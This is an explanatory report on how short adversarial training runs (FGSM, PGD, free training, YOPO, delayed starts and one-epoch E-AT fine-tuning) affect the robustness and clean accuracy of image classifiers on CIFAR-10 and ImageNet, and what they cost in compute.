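# Single-epoch adversarial training: how much robustness very short training gives, and what it costs

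## What is adversarial training, and why does it cost so much?

Adversarial training trains a neural network so that small, deliberately chosen changes to its inputs do not make it fail. Throughout training, an algorithm looks for a slight change to each example that pushes the network towards a wrong answer, and the network learns from the changed example. Researchers have worked on the method mostly with image classifiers, and it is one of the few defences against such tampering that later attacks have not broken. But it takes a lot of computing time. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) wrote in *Fast Is Better than Free* that robust training often takes ten times as long as standard training. Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026), in *SORA*, still describe the computation required by standard adversarial training as a severe limit on its use with large datasets and deep networks.

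### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a model gets it wrong. The best-known one is an altered photograph of a panda in Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. GoogLeNet, an image classifier, labelled the original photograph "panda" with 57.7% confidence. Goodfellow and colleagues shifted every pixel value by 0.007, which on GoogLeNet's internal scale is the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record. People can't see the difference, but GoogLeNet labelled the altered version "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence.

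Such a small change can do this because the attacker chooses its direction for each input. A single linear unit multiplies each of its *n* inputs by a weight and adds up the results. If an attacker raises every input that has a positive weight by a tiny amount ε, and lowers every input that has a negative weight by the same amount, all the changes push the output up. It rises by ε × *m* × *n*, where *m* is the average absolute value of the weights. The effect on the output therefore grows with the number of inputs, although each input changes by only ε, and even a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 inputs. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks behave linearly enough for the same attack to work on them.

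Random noise has no such effect, because its contributions mostly cancel. Training on noise would add almost no computation, but it gave no real improvement when Goodfellow and colleagues tried it on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. Their undefended network misclassified 89.4% of adversarial examples. After training with random noise of the same size as the attack, the error rate was 86.2% or 90.4%, depending on the kind of noise. Training on adversarial examples reduced it to 17.9%, though only against the same simple attack used in training, and stronger attacks came later. The useful alteration has to come from the network's own gradient, which measures how the loss changes with each pixel, and calculating that gradient requires the extra computation.

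### The training problem

A network is robust only against a stated set of changes, called the threat model. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, define it as the set of all valid inputs within distance ε of the original. This definition requires choosing a measure of distance and a value of ε, the perturbation budget. The most common measure for images is the ℓ∞ norm, which is the largest change to any single pixel value. With a budget of 8/255, the attacker can change every pixel value in the image by up to 8 of 255 brightness steps, or about 3% of the range. That is the usual budget for CIFAR-10, a dataset of 32-by-32 photographs in ten classes that much of this research uses. For ImageNet, which has larger photographs and many more classes, 2/255 and 4/255 are common. A network trained only on ℓ∞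 changes gains limited protection against changes measured in other ways.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave the training problem the form that nearly all later work uses:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\right]$$

Here θ is the network's weights, *x* is an input with correct label *y*, δ is the alteration, and *L* is the loss, a number that is high when the network is wrong. The inner part is the attack, which finds the permitted δ that makes the loss largest. The outer part is training, which chooses the weights that make this worst loss small, on average over the data. Ordinary training is the same expression without the "max". If the worst loss on an input is small enough, no permitted change to that input can fool the network.

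Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so every practical method approximates it. Mądry and colleagues gave evidence that a decent approximation is possible. For individual test images, they ran gradient-based searches from 100,000 random points around each image until the loss levelled off. The searches ended at many different points, but the losses there were closely clustered, with no outliers. A better attack that relies only on gradients is therefore unlikely to find a much higher loss, though isolated points with much higher loss could still exist.

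To improve the weights when the loss contains a maximum, we can find the worst δ, hold it fixed, and take an ordinary training step on *x* + δ. This method comes from Danskin's theorem, a classical result whose conditions do not strictly hold for neural networks, because their loss has kinks and the worst δ is found only approximately. The adversarial loss still fell steadily in the experiments of Mądry and colleagues.

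### FGSM and PGD

The cheapest serious attempt at the inner problem is the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM, which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced along with the panda:

$$\delta = \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\right)$$

FGSM treats the loss as linear around *x*. Under that assumption, the worst permitted change moves every pixel by the full budget, in the direction given by the sign of the gradient. This takes one forward pass through the network to compute the loss and one backward pass to compute the gradient. The answer is exact for a linear classifier such as logistic regression, but for a deep network it is only as good as the assumption that the loss stays linear across the whole budget. Mądry and colleagues found that the assumption often holds well enough for small budgets. At larger ones, their networks trained on plain FGSM examples had no robustness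 to stronger attacks.

Projected gradient descent, or PGD, replaces the one large step with several small ones and looks at the slope again before each. Training on one batch of images goes like this:

1. Set δ to zero, or to a random point inside the budget.
2. Run a forward and a backward pass on *x* + δ to get the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels.
3. Move each pixel value by a small step α in the direction of the gradient's sign.
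4. Clip δ so that no pixel has moved by more than ε, and clip the image to the valid range of pixel values.
5. Go back to step 2 until the attack has taken *K* steps.
6. Run one more forward and backward pass on the finished *x* + δ, this time to update the weights.

For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used seven steps of 2/255 with a budget of 8/255, a setting known as PGD-7. Seven such steps could change a pixel value by 14 brightness levels, so clipping is needed to keep the change within 8. A pixel can also reach the edge of the budget and turn back when the slope changes, which cannot happen in a single FGSM step. The resulting network correctly classified 87.3% of unmodified test images and 45.8% of images under a 20-step PGD attack. After ordinary training, the same architecture reached 95.2% on unmodified images but had almost no resistance to attack.

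### Counting the cost

An epoch of ordinary training takes one forward and backward pass over the dataset. In adversarial training, each of the *K* attack steps needs such a pass, and the weight update needs another. A run of *T* epochs therefore takes about as much compute as *T* × (*K* + 1) ordinary epochs.

| Training run | Epochs (*T*) | Attack steps (*K*) | Cost in ordinary epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
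| PGD-7, full length | 205 | 7 | 1,640 |
| FGSM, short schedule | 15 | 1 | 30 |
| PGD-7, one epoch | 1 | 7 | 8 |
| FGSM, one epoch | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The 205-epoch figure for Mądry and colleagues' published training code and the 15-epoch schedule both come from Wong and colleagues. They also timed the methods on CIFAR-10 with the same network and type of graphics card, which allows a check on the formula. An epoch of PGD-7 took 104.94 seconds and an epoch of FGSM took 25.36 seconds, a ratio of 4.1. The formula predicts 8 to 2, or 4.

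The third timing is for "free" adversarial training, which Ali Shafahi and colleagues published in 2019. This method computes the gradient for the attack and the gradient for the weights in the same backward pass, so one of its epochs should take about as long as an ordinary epoch. One epoch took 13.08 seconds. The three timings are in the ratio 8.0 to 1.9 to 1, very close to the 8 to 2 to 1 expected from counting passes, so data loading and other overheads evidently did not matter much in this setting.

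The formula leaves out the time each pass takes, which depends on the network and the hardware and can outweigh everything else in a headline comparison. Wong and colleagues ran the original PGD-7 code on their own machine and needed 4,966 minutes, or almost 83 hours. Their 15 epochs of FGSM took 6.34 minutes and reached 45% robust accuracy, about the same as PGD-7. Of this roughly 780-fold speed-up, a factor of about 14 comes from training for 15 epochs instead of 205, and a factor of about 4 comes from using one attack step instead of seven. The remaining factor of about 14 comes from faster passes, since the original code used a different network and no half-precision arithmetic. Faster passes would speed up ordinary training as well.

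### Fewer epochs or fewer attack steps

Reducing either the number of epochs, *T*, or the number of attack steps, *K*, reduces the compute that adversarial training needs, and the two are easy to confuse. In single-epoch training, the network sees each example once, however many steps the attack takes. In single-step training, each attack takes one gradient step, however many epochs the training lasts. One epoch of PGD-7 is single-epoch training with a fairly strong attack, and it takes as much compute as 8 ordinary epochs. A hundred epochs of FGSM is single-step training, and it takes as much compute as 200 ordinary epochs.

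In the research literature, "fast" adversarial training almost always means using fewer attack steps. The survey *Adversarial Training* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) separates conventional from "fast" adversarial training by whether the attack takes several steps or one, and *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* (2026) describes fast methods in the same way. Neither definition involves the number of epochs. *FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026), a controlled comparison of over twenty "fast" methods, trained every model for 100 epochs. On CIFAR-10, its standard PGD training took 6,954 seconds and FGSM with a random starting point took 1,902, a 3.7-fold saving that came entirely from the attack. Teymourian and colleagues compared the training times of fast methods at 30 epochs, which is shorter but still well above one.

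A paper with "fast" in its title may therefore contain no evidence about what one epoch, or five, can do. Cutting attack steps carries a different risk from cutting epochs. With fewer steps the attack is weaker, and the network may learn to resist only that attack. With fewer epochs the network has less time to learn, even if the attack is strong. 100 epochs of FGSM can therefore go well without showing that a single epoch is enough, or go badly without counting against a single epoch of PGD.

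"Free" adversarial training repeats each batch several times in a row, updating the weights each time, and its published epoch counts include the repeats. An ImageNet run that Wong and colleagues list as 92 epochs, with four repeats per batch, made 23 passes over the data. Even one pass of such a run would not be single-epoch training in the sense used here, because the network would train on each image four times.

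### What counts as robust, and as usable

Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test inputs that a trained model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under a named attack with a stated budget. Robust accuracy is only an upper bound on the model's true robustness, because another attack may succeed on an image where the named one failed. Mądry and colleagues, for example, reported that the same CIFAR-10 network had a robust accuracy of 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under 7-step PGD and 45.8% under 20-step PGD.

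Croce and Hein built AutoAttack to give researchers a common test. It is a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning by the user, and an image counts as misclassified if any of them succeeds. AutoAttack reduced the robust accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 model to 44.0%, not far below the original figure. Across 49 models from published papers, it gave a lower robust accuracy than the papers had reported in all but one case, and the drop was more than ten percentage points in 13 cases.

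One common reason for such drops is gradient masking. FGSM and PGD follow the gradient to find damaging changes to an input, so they fail when the gradient doesn't point towards those changes, even if they exist close by. This makes a vulnerable model look robust. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences that a leading conference had accepted that year and found that seven depended on this effect. They broke six of the seven completely and the other partially. Adversarial training with PGD was among the nine and did not depend on gradient masking, and the network of Mądry and colleagues kept 47% accuracy in their tests. That network was trained for a long time against a multi-step attack, so versions that use less compute need to be tested separately.

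In this report, a model trained with little compute has "usable" robustness if it comes close to the robust accuracy of full-length training, under strong attacks such as AutoAttack and with the same perturbation budget, at a stated loss of clean accuracy. The definition includes both robustness and clean accuracy because a network that gives every image the same label is perfectly robust but classifies only a tenth of CIFAR-10 images correctly.

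In Croce and Hein's evaluation, the FGSM model of Wong and colleagues scored 83.3% clean accuracy and 43.2% under AutoAttack, against 87.1% and 44.0% for the PGD model of Mądry and colleagues. The FGSM model, which took less compute to train, was thus about four points lower in clean accuracy and less than one point lower in robust accuracy. It seems to have come from a longer run than the 15-epoch one, since the robust accuracy that Croce and Hein list as originally reported matches a 12-minute run in the paper by Wong and colleagues, or about 29 epochs at 25 seconds each.

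The choice of baseline matters even more. In the same evaluation, a model that Leslie Rice and colleagues published in 2020 reached 85.3% accuracy on clean images and 53.4% under AutoAttack, which is two points higher than the FGSM model on clean images and ten points higher under attack. The FGSM model looks good for its short training when compared with Mądry's network, but clearly worse than Rice's. The three models do not share an architecture, so training length cannot explain all of these differences. A fair test would compare a short run with a well-tuned long run of the same network.

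## How few epochs are enough to train a robust network from scratch?

On CIFAR-10, ten epochs of PGD-7 or fifteen epochs of FGSM are enough to reach 45% robust accuracy at a budget of 8/255, about the level that Mądry and colleagues reached with 205 epochs. The ten- and fifteen-epoch figures come from Wong and colleagues, who searched for the shortest run of each method that would pass 45%. There is little published evidence on runs shorter than ten epochs, and almost none on a single epoch from scratch. The limited evidence suggests that one epoch is too few for a dataset as small as CIFAR-10.

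### Getting more out of each batch

Two methods from 2019 cut the cost of adversarial training by doing more with each batch of images. In "free" adversarial training, the attack and the weight update share one backward pass. Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Training for Free!*, treat each batch as follows:

1. Run one forward and one backward pass on *x* + δ, and keep both the gradient for the weights and the gradient for the pixels.
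2. Update the weights.
3. Move every pixel value by ε in the direction of its gradient's sign, and clip δ to the budget.
4. Repeat steps 1 to 3 on the same batch until it has had *m* rounds, then go on to the next batch and keep δ as the starting point.

Each replay adds one step to the attack and also updates the network. To keep the total number of weight updates the same, Shafahi and colleagues divided the number of passes over the data by the number of replays, *m*. With *m* = 8, their CIFAR-10 network kept 46.8% accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack, compared with 45.8% for the PGD-7 network of Mądry and colleagues. Training took 785 minutes, compared with 5,418 for PGD-7 and 780 for ordinary training of the same network. Fewer replays gave weaker networks (33.9% with *m* = 2 and 41.2% with *m* = 4), and ten replays were no better than eight. On CIFAR-100, a harder dataset with 100 classes,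 eight replays gave 25.9% and PGD-7 gave 22.8%.

Shafahi and colleagues found that a network trained without adversarial examples had higher clean accuracy than the PGD-7 network even when each batch was replayed 16 times. They ran this test because a network that sees the same batch eight times in a row might forget earlier batches.

Free training makes fewer passes over the data but not fewer weight updates. Wong and colleagues list the published CIFAR-10 code at 205 epochs, which with eight replays means about 26 passes over the data. The network still makes as many updates as in 205 ordinary epochs. Nearly all of the saving comes from the attack, which takes less compute.

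Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *You Only Propagate Once*, found a different saving. Their method, YOPO, uses the fact that an alteration δ enters the network only through the first layer. Let *f*₀ be the first layer, and let *p* be the gradient of the loss with respect to that layer's output. By the chain rule, the gradient that the attack needs is

$$\nabla_\delta L = p \cdot \nabla_\delta f_0(x+\delta)$$

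Calculating *p* takes a forward and a backward pass through the whole network, while the other factor involves a single layer. PGD recalculates both at every step. In each of *m* rounds per batch, YOPO calculates *p* once and holds it fixed for *n* attack steps. YOPO-5-3 thus takes 15 attack steps with roughly the computation of five full forward and backward passes. The fixed *p* becomes less accurate as δ changes, because the gradients in the later layers change too, so *n* has to stay small. YOPO also updates the weights using the sum of the weight gradients from all *m* rounds, whereas PGD training uses only the gradient from the finished attack.

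Zhang and colleagues compared the methods on CIFAR-10 with a large network, Wide ResNet34:

| Training method | Robust accuracy (PGD-20) | Training time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0% | 233 |
| PGD-3 | 39.2% | 1,134 |
| PGD-5 | 43.9% | 1,574 |
| PGD-10 | 47.0% | 2,713 |
| Free, *m* = 8 | 47.0% | 667 |
| YOPO-3-5 | 43.0% | 299 |
| YOPO-5-3 | 48.0% | 476 |

YOPO-5-3's lead over Free in robust accuracy is not meaningful. Shafahi and colleagues ran Free with ten replays on the same network and batch size, and it reached 48.03%, compared with 47.98% for YOPO's best result.

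The times in the table also suggest that much of YOPO's speed-up comes from training for fewer epochs. According to Zhang and colleagues, an epoch of YOPO-5-3 takes about as much compute as an epoch of PGD-5, yet the full YOPO-5-3 run took 476 minutes and the full PGD-5 run took 1,574. If both ran on the same hardware, the YOPO run must have lasted only about 30% as many epochs. The same comparison between YOPO-3-5 and PGD-3 gives 26%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that using every round's weight gradient may help the network converge in fewer epochs.

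### FGSM from a random starting point

Free training takes full-size FGSM steps and resists PGD attacks, but training on plain FGSM examples was known to fail against them. Wong and colleagues looked for the difference and settled on the starting point. Plain FGSM starts from the unaltered image, while Free starts from whatever δ the previous batch left behind. An alteration computed for other images is not a sensible place to start, so they guessed that any non-zero start would work as well. Their version of FGSM training treats each batch as follows:

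1. Draw every entry of δ at random, with equal chance anywhere between −ε and ε.
2. Run a forward and a backward pass on *x* + δ to get the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels.
3. Add α × sign(gradient) to δ, with α = 1.25ε.
4. Clip every entry of δ to the range from −ε to ε.
5. Run a forward and a backward pass on the new *x* + δ, and update the weights.

This method differs from the FGSM of 2014 only in its random start and larger step. Wong and colleagues tested both in 30-epoch runs on CIFAR-10. With a step of 8/255, starting from the previous batch's δ gave 42.4% robust accuracy, and a random start gave 44.0%. Raising the step to 10/255 gave 46.1%. With a start at zero or a step of 16/255, robust accuracy fell to 0%, a sudden failure that they named catastrophic overfitting.

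A larger step pushes more pixels to the limit of the permitted change. A pixel's alteration starts anywhere from −8 to 8 brightness steps. If the attack then adds 8, the alteration reaches the upper limit only when it started at 0 or above, which happens about half the time. Adding 10 brings it to the limit about 62% of the time. Adding 16 always does, so the network never trains on anything between the extremes. Wong and colleagues proposed that training examples need to cover the whole range of permitted changes, which they don't in either of the failed settings.

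Florian Tramèr and colleagues had already tried a random start in 2017. Their start moved every pixel by exactly half the budget, and a step then covered the other half. When Wong and colleagues repeated this on MNIST with ten random seeds, it averaged 34.6% robust accuracy with a standard deviation of 36 points, so some runs worked and others collapsed. Their own version averaged 86.2% with a standard deviation of less than one point.

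For small MNIST networks, mixed-integer programming, an exact search method, can prove whether any permitted change to a test image fools the network. At a budget of 0.1 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, it certified 96.8% of test images for the network trained with single-step FGSM and 96.7% for the one trained with PGD. The robustness from single-step training in this case therefore did not depend on testing with a weak attack. The method is too slow for CIFAR-10, where only attacks can provide evidence.

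### The shortest runs on CIFAR-10

FGSM with a random start reduces the number of attack steps. To reduce the number of epochs as well, Wong and colleagues borrowed a cyclic learning rate from DAWNBench, a Stanford competition in fast ordinary training that ran from 2017 to 2020. The learning rate sets how far each update moves the weights. Conventional schedules hold it high for dozens of epochs and then cut it in sudden steps. The cyclic schedule raises it linearly from zero to a maximum over the first half of the run, then lowers it back to zero over the second half. Even a short run therefore ends with small updates, which let the weights settle. They also borrowed half-precision arithmetic, which makes each epoch faster but does not change how many epochs the network needs.

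They then trained networks for many different total lengths, with a complete learning-rate cycle for each length and three runs per setting. All used the same mid-sized network, PreAct ResNet18. The attack in the evaluation was PGD with 50 steps of 2/255 and ten random restarts, so an image counted as correct only if all ten attempts failed. These are the shortest runs that reached 45%:

| Method | Epochs as published | Passes over the data | Cost in ordinary epochs | Time (minutes) |
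|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-7 | 10 | 10 | 80 | 17.49 |
| FGSM, random start | 15 | 15 | 30 | 6.34 |
| Free, *m* = 8 | 80 | 10 | 80 | 17.44 |

PGD-7 needed a third fewer epochs than FGSM but took almost three times as long to train. Its stronger attack evidently makes each epoch more useful, but not by the factor of four needed to offset the extra time per epoch. FGSM is therefore the better choice here for minimizing training time, while PGD-7 is better if each image can be used only a few times.

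Free lost its advantage in this comparison, taking as long as PGD-7 and making the same number of passes over the data, because it gained less from the cyclic schedule. Wong and colleagues raised each method's maximum learning rate as high as training allowed, which was 0.04 for Free and 0.2 for the other two.

The 45% target is modest. It matches the results published from 2017 to 2019, but the well-tuned long run by Leslie Rice and colleagues reached 53.4% under AutoAttack, a harder test. Wong and colleagues' PGD-7 training improved to 50.7% when they extended it to 40 epochs, which took 69 minutes, so ten epochs were not enough for PGD-7 to reach its best accuracy on this network.

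FGSM gained much less from longer training, rising from 45% at 15 epochs to 46.1% at 30. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (2020), 50 epochs of FGSM with a cyclic schedule reached 46.8% robust accuracy, slightly above the best point of a conventional 200-epoch run. The same study found that a cyclic run with too few epochs produces a weaker network, and that one with too many starts to lose robustness on test images.

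Longer FGSM runs take more time and are also more prone to catastrophic overfitting. *Reliably fast adversarial training via latent adversarial perturbation* (2021) reproduced Wong and colleagues' robust accuracy with their settings but ran into catastrophic overfitting after extending training to 30 epochs, although Wong and colleagues' own 30-epoch run had avoided it. *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) describes the method as compatible only with a cyclic schedule and a limited number of epochs, which leaves it less robust than full PGD training.

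All the figures in the sweep come from PGD attacks, and AutoAttack usually gives lower ones. Croce and Hein measured 43.2% for the released FGSM model. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) applied random-start FGSM to a larger network, WRN-28-10, and found only 35.8% under AutoAttack, averaged over three seeds. The networks and training settings differ, so the gap does not show that the original result was wrong, but it suggests that 45% is near the top of what this recipe gives and that other networks may need different settings.

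### ImageNet in 15 epochs

ImageNet is too large for a sweep of this kind, so Wong and colleagues used a single 15-epoch schedule, again based on DAWNBench entries. It starts with small images and moves to larger ones:

| Phase | Epochs | Image size | Time (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 160 pixels | 2.01 |
| 2 | 6 | 352 pixels | 5.34 |
| 3 | 3 | whole image | 4.80 |

An epoch in the last phase took 96 minutes, almost five times as long as one in the first, so the epoch count alone is a poor measure of how long such a schedule takes. The six epochs on the smallest images took only about a sixth of the total time.

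After just over 12 hours of FGSM training on four consumer graphics cards, the network had a robust accuracy of 43.4% at a budget of 2/255, under the same attack with 50 steps and ten restarts. Free training with four replays reached 43.3% after 52 hours on the same machine. Part of that gap arose because the 52-hour run used full precision. With half precision, Free would have taken about 39 hours, so the like-for-like speed-up is about 3.2 times rather than 4.3. At a budget of 4/255, FGSM had slightly lower robust accuracy than Free, 30.2% against 31.1%. Its clean accuracy was lower at both budgets.

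The two methods are closer when measured in passes over the data, since FGSM takes 15 and Free takes 23. On both datasets, the best-documented short schedules from scratch need 10 to 15 passes to match the older long runs.

### What one to five epochs give

It is hard to find a published robust accuracy, measured with a strong attack, for one epoch of training from scratch on CIFAR-10. Wong and colleagues tested different numbers of epochs, but they presented the results as a graph and gave numbers only for the point where each method passed 45%. PGD-7 needed at least ten epochs to pass 45% and FGSM needed at least fifteen, so shorter runs must have ended below that level. They did not state the accuracy at one or five epochs.

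As a side test on ImageNet, Wong and colleagues ran Free training with the same fast schedule as FGSM, for five passes over the data with three replays per batch. At a budget of 4/255, the network kept about 22% accuracy under attack, roughly three quarters of the 30.2% reached by 15 epochs of FGSM. Ten passes raised its accuracy to between 27% and 28%, depending on the step size. They warned that they had not tuned the schedule for Free, so a better five-pass result may be possible. Because of the replays, the network trained on each image 15 times in the five-pass run.

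Longer runs also provide evidence when robustness is tested during training. In *Fast Training of Deep Neural Networks Robust to Adversarial Perturbations*, Goodwin, Brown and Helus (2020) trained networks for 150 epochs, tested them every five epochs, and noted when each was most robust. They measured the size of adversarial changes by the ℓ2 norm, the straight-line distance between two images. One of their PGD-7 networks, trained on Restricted ImageNet (a selection of ImageNet photographs grouped into a few broad classes), was most robust after 2.6 hours of a 38.8-hour run, around epoch 10.

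That single run is weak evidence that a short schedule is enough. By the same calculation, the other six adversarially trained networks that Goodwin and colleagues timed peaked between about epoch 65 and epoch 127, always after the first cut in the learning rate at epoch 50. Restricted ImageNet also has 257,735 training images, so ten epochs on it use about as many images as 52 epochs on CIFAR-10.

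A network measured early in a long training run is likely to be less robust than one from a run planned to be that short, so per-epoch curves from long runs are a poor substitute for short runs. After one epoch of a 150-epoch schedule, the learning rate is still high and the weights are still changing a lot. A run planned to last one epoch would lower the learning rate before the end.

Recent work has done little to show how few epochs are enough. Pan and Yao, and separately Teymourian and colleagues, compared fast methods on long schedules, and the 2021 study of latent perturbations used 30 epochs for most of its methods. None of these comparisons was meant to find the shortest useful run.

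Ordinary training, which involves no attacker, gives a rough idea of how demanding a single epoch would be. *94% on CIFAR-10 in 3.29 Seconds on a Single GPU* (Jordan, 2024) started from a well-tuned baseline that took 45 epochs to reach 94% clean accuracy. Setting the first layer's weights from the statistics of small image patches, instead of at random, cut this to 21 epochs. Further changes to the initial weights, the optimiser, the image flipping and the way the network makes its predictions cut it to 9.9. Even after years of competition over training speed, this was still about as many epochs as Wong and colleagues' PGD-7 run took.

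The comparison is rough, because Jordan was minimising seconds rather than epochs, and 94% is much higher than a robust network can usually reach. But one epoch of CIFAR-10 with a batch size of 128 is only 391 weight updates, while the ten-epoch PGD-7 run had 3,910. A network that starts from random weights has to learn both to recognise the classes and to resist the attack in those 391 updates. It would probably gain some robustness, but well short of 45%.

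### Starting with ordinary epochs

If a network has to learn the classes before it can learn much from an attack, the early epochs need not be adversarial. Gupta, Dube and Verma (2020) tested this idea in *Improving the affordability of robustness training for DNNs*. They trained a CIFAR-10 network adversarially for 155 epochs with PGD-10, then attacked the finished network with adversarial examples made from earlier versions of itself. It classified examples from the first epochs about as well as unaltered images. The attacks at the start of training had used a lot of compute but had little to do with the final network's weaknesses.

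Their alternative, delayed adversarial training, begins with ordinary training and switches to PGD-10 examples when the training loss stops falling, meaning that one epoch's loss is within a set percentage of the average over the preceding few epochs. Robust accuracy is close to zero before the switch, then rises very quickly, faster than in a network trained adversarially from the beginning.

The table shows their results for the WideResNet-28x10 network at 8/255. The last column is an estimate based on their timings, which were 2.2 hours for 155 ordinary epochs and 14.7 hours for 155 adversarial ones.

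| Schedule | Time (hours) | Robust accuracy (PGD-10) | Adversarial epochs (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial throughout | 14.7 | 48.5% | 155 |
| Delayed start | 7.8 | 49.7% | 70 |
| Adversarial throughout, stopped early | 10.9 | 49.2% | 115 |
| Delayed start, stopped early | 4.1 | 53.6% | 30 |

The best network had the fewest adversarial epochs. About 85 ordinary epochs followed by about 30 adversarial ones gave robustness five points higher than 155 adversarial epochs did, though a gain that large was unusual. With ResNet-50, the delayed and shortened run reached 41.6% robust accuracy in 1.8 hours, compared with 41.0% in 6.8 hours for the full adversarial run. On CIFAR-100, the delayed start cut training time by more than 40% and left robust accuracy unchanged. The early adversarial epochs therefore seem to have been unnecessary, and dropping them sometimes helped.

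Gupta and colleagues attribute the improvement to reduced overfitting. They argue that a network trained adversarially from the start fits itself to early attacks that soon become irrelevant. As evidence, they report that the delayed networks had a higher loss on training examples but did better on test images. However, these figures come from PGD-10, the attack they also used in training. The two schedules gave similar results in tests with more steps and larger budgets, but the comparison does not include AutoAttack.

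A delayed start could in principle be combined with the methods of Wong and colleagues, since it does not depend on which attack follows the switch. The savings would be smaller, because by the counting formula, replacing an FGSM epoch with an ordinary one saves only one pass, compared with ten for a PGD-10 epoch. Gupta and colleagues also tried a schedule about half as long, on which the delayed start cut training time by 28%, from 9.5 to 6.8 hours, and gave almost two points more robust accuracy than adversarial training throughout.

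The switch to adversarial examples can also come too late. When Gupta and colleagues waited until after the learning rate had dropped, the final network did worse on both clean and adversarial test images. They concluded that training an ordinary network to full convergence before switching is not feasible. They attribute this to the low learning rate, which they say keeps the network from adapting to the new examples. The learning rate stayed low after the switch in those runs, so they do not show what would happen if it were raised again.

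## Can a single epoch of fine-tuning make an existing network robust?

One epoch of fine-tuning can make a network that already resists one kind of attack resist others too. Fine-tuning means continuing to train a network from its existing weights instead of starting from random ones. Croce and Hein (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single l_p-Threat Models*, fine-tuned robust ImageNet networks for one epoch and gave them some robustness against attacks that had previously succeeded on almost every image. Results are weaker for ordinary networks, which have had no adversarial training. The runs described below last from two to fifty epochs, and many lose a lot of clean accuracy.

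The total compute behind a short run also depends on the starting network. A robust network has already had adversarial training, usually a full-length run, before the extra epoch begins. If the starting network is ordinary, all of the robustness has to come from the short run.

### Three norms, two attacks

Croce and Hein used the ℓ1 norm, which is the sum of all the changes, as well as the ℓ∞ and ℓ2 norms. An ℓ1 limit lets an attacker change a few pixels a great deal, whereas an ℓ∞ limit caps the change to each pixel. The ℓ2 norm lies in between. A ResNet-18 they trained on CIFAR-10 against ℓ∞ attacks kept 48.1% accuracy under those attacks but only 7.7% under ℓ1 attacks.

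They wanted networks that withstand ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 attacks, so they measured robust accuracy over the union of the norms. An image counts as correct only if all three attacks fail on it. The budgets, in that order, were 8/255, 0.5 and 12 on CIFAR-10, and 4/255, 2 and 255 on ImageNet.

An obvious way to train for robustness to ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks is to run all three on every batch and learn from the most damaging one. On CIFAR-10 this took 466 seconds per epoch, compared with 151 for ℓ∞ training alone. Croce and Hein's method, E-AT (extreme norms adversarial training), runs one attack per batch, either ℓ1 or ℓ∞, and never trains on ℓ2 attacks. It took 160 seconds per epoch.

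The reason for leaving out ℓ2 is geometric. The changes allowed by an ℓ∞ budget form a cube around the image, those allowed by an ℓ1 budget form a diamond whose corners stick out through the cube's faces, and those allowed by an ℓ2 budget form a ball. With the CIFAR-10 budgets, the largest ball that fits inside the union of the cube and the diamond has a radius of about 0.22, well short of the 0.5 needed.

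For a linear classifier, though, robustness inside the two shapes guarantees more. Its decision boundary is flat. If all of the cube and all of the diamond lie on the correct side of a flat boundary, so does every straight line that joins a point in one to a point in the other. Filling in all those lines gives a larger shape, the convex hull. The largest ball inside it has a radius of almost exactly

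$$\epsilon_2 \approx \sqrt{\epsilon_1 \cdot \epsilon_\infty}$$

For CIFAR-10 that is √(12 × 8/255), or about 0.61, which is more than the budget of 0.5. For ImageNet it is √(255 × 4/255), or 2, which equals the budget.

The formula is only a rule of thumb for deep networks, because they are not linear, but two experiments support it. When Croce and Hein ran all three attacks during training, the ℓ2 attack almost never gave the highest loss. They also fine-tuned networks with different pairs of ℓ1 and ℓ∞ budgets that had the same product, and the resulting networks had similar ℓ2 robustness.

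In a long run from scratch, E-AT can pick between its two attacks at random with equal chances. One epoch leaves less room for batches spent on an attack that the network already resists, so for fine-tuning the chance of picking each attack depends on how often it currently succeeds:

$$P(\ell_p) = \frac{\mathrm{err}_p}{\mathrm{err}_1 + \mathrm{err}_\infty}, \qquad p \in \{1, \infty\}$$

Here err is a running average of the share of training images that the network gets wrong under that attack. The method computes it from batches it has already attacked, so it needs no extra computation. A network with 29.8% robust accuracy against ℓ∞ attacks and none against ℓ1 attacks has error rates of about 70% and 100%, so the ℓ1 attack would get about 59% of the batches at first, and a smaller share as the network improves. The weighting accounts for little of the result, adding at most 0.7 points to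 robust accuracy over the union in three-epoch runs on CIFAR-10.

### One epoch on ImageNet

Croce and Hein applied one epoch of E-AT to several published ImageNet networks. Each table entry gives the percent accuracy before and after that epoch. DeiT-S and XCiT-S are vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches.

| Starting network | Clean | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
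| ResNet-50, robust to ℓ∞ | 62.9 → 58.0 | 29.8 → 27.3 | 17.7 → 41.1 | 0.0 → 24.0 | 0.0 → 21.7 |
| DeiT-S, robust to ℓ∞ | 66.4 → 62.6 | 35.6 → 32.2 | 40.1 → 46.1 | 3.1 → 24.8 | 3.1 → 23.6 |
| XCiT-S, robust to ℓ∞ | 72.8 → 68.0 | 41.7 → 36.4 | 45.3 → 51.3 | 2.7 → 28.4 | 2.7 → 26.7 |
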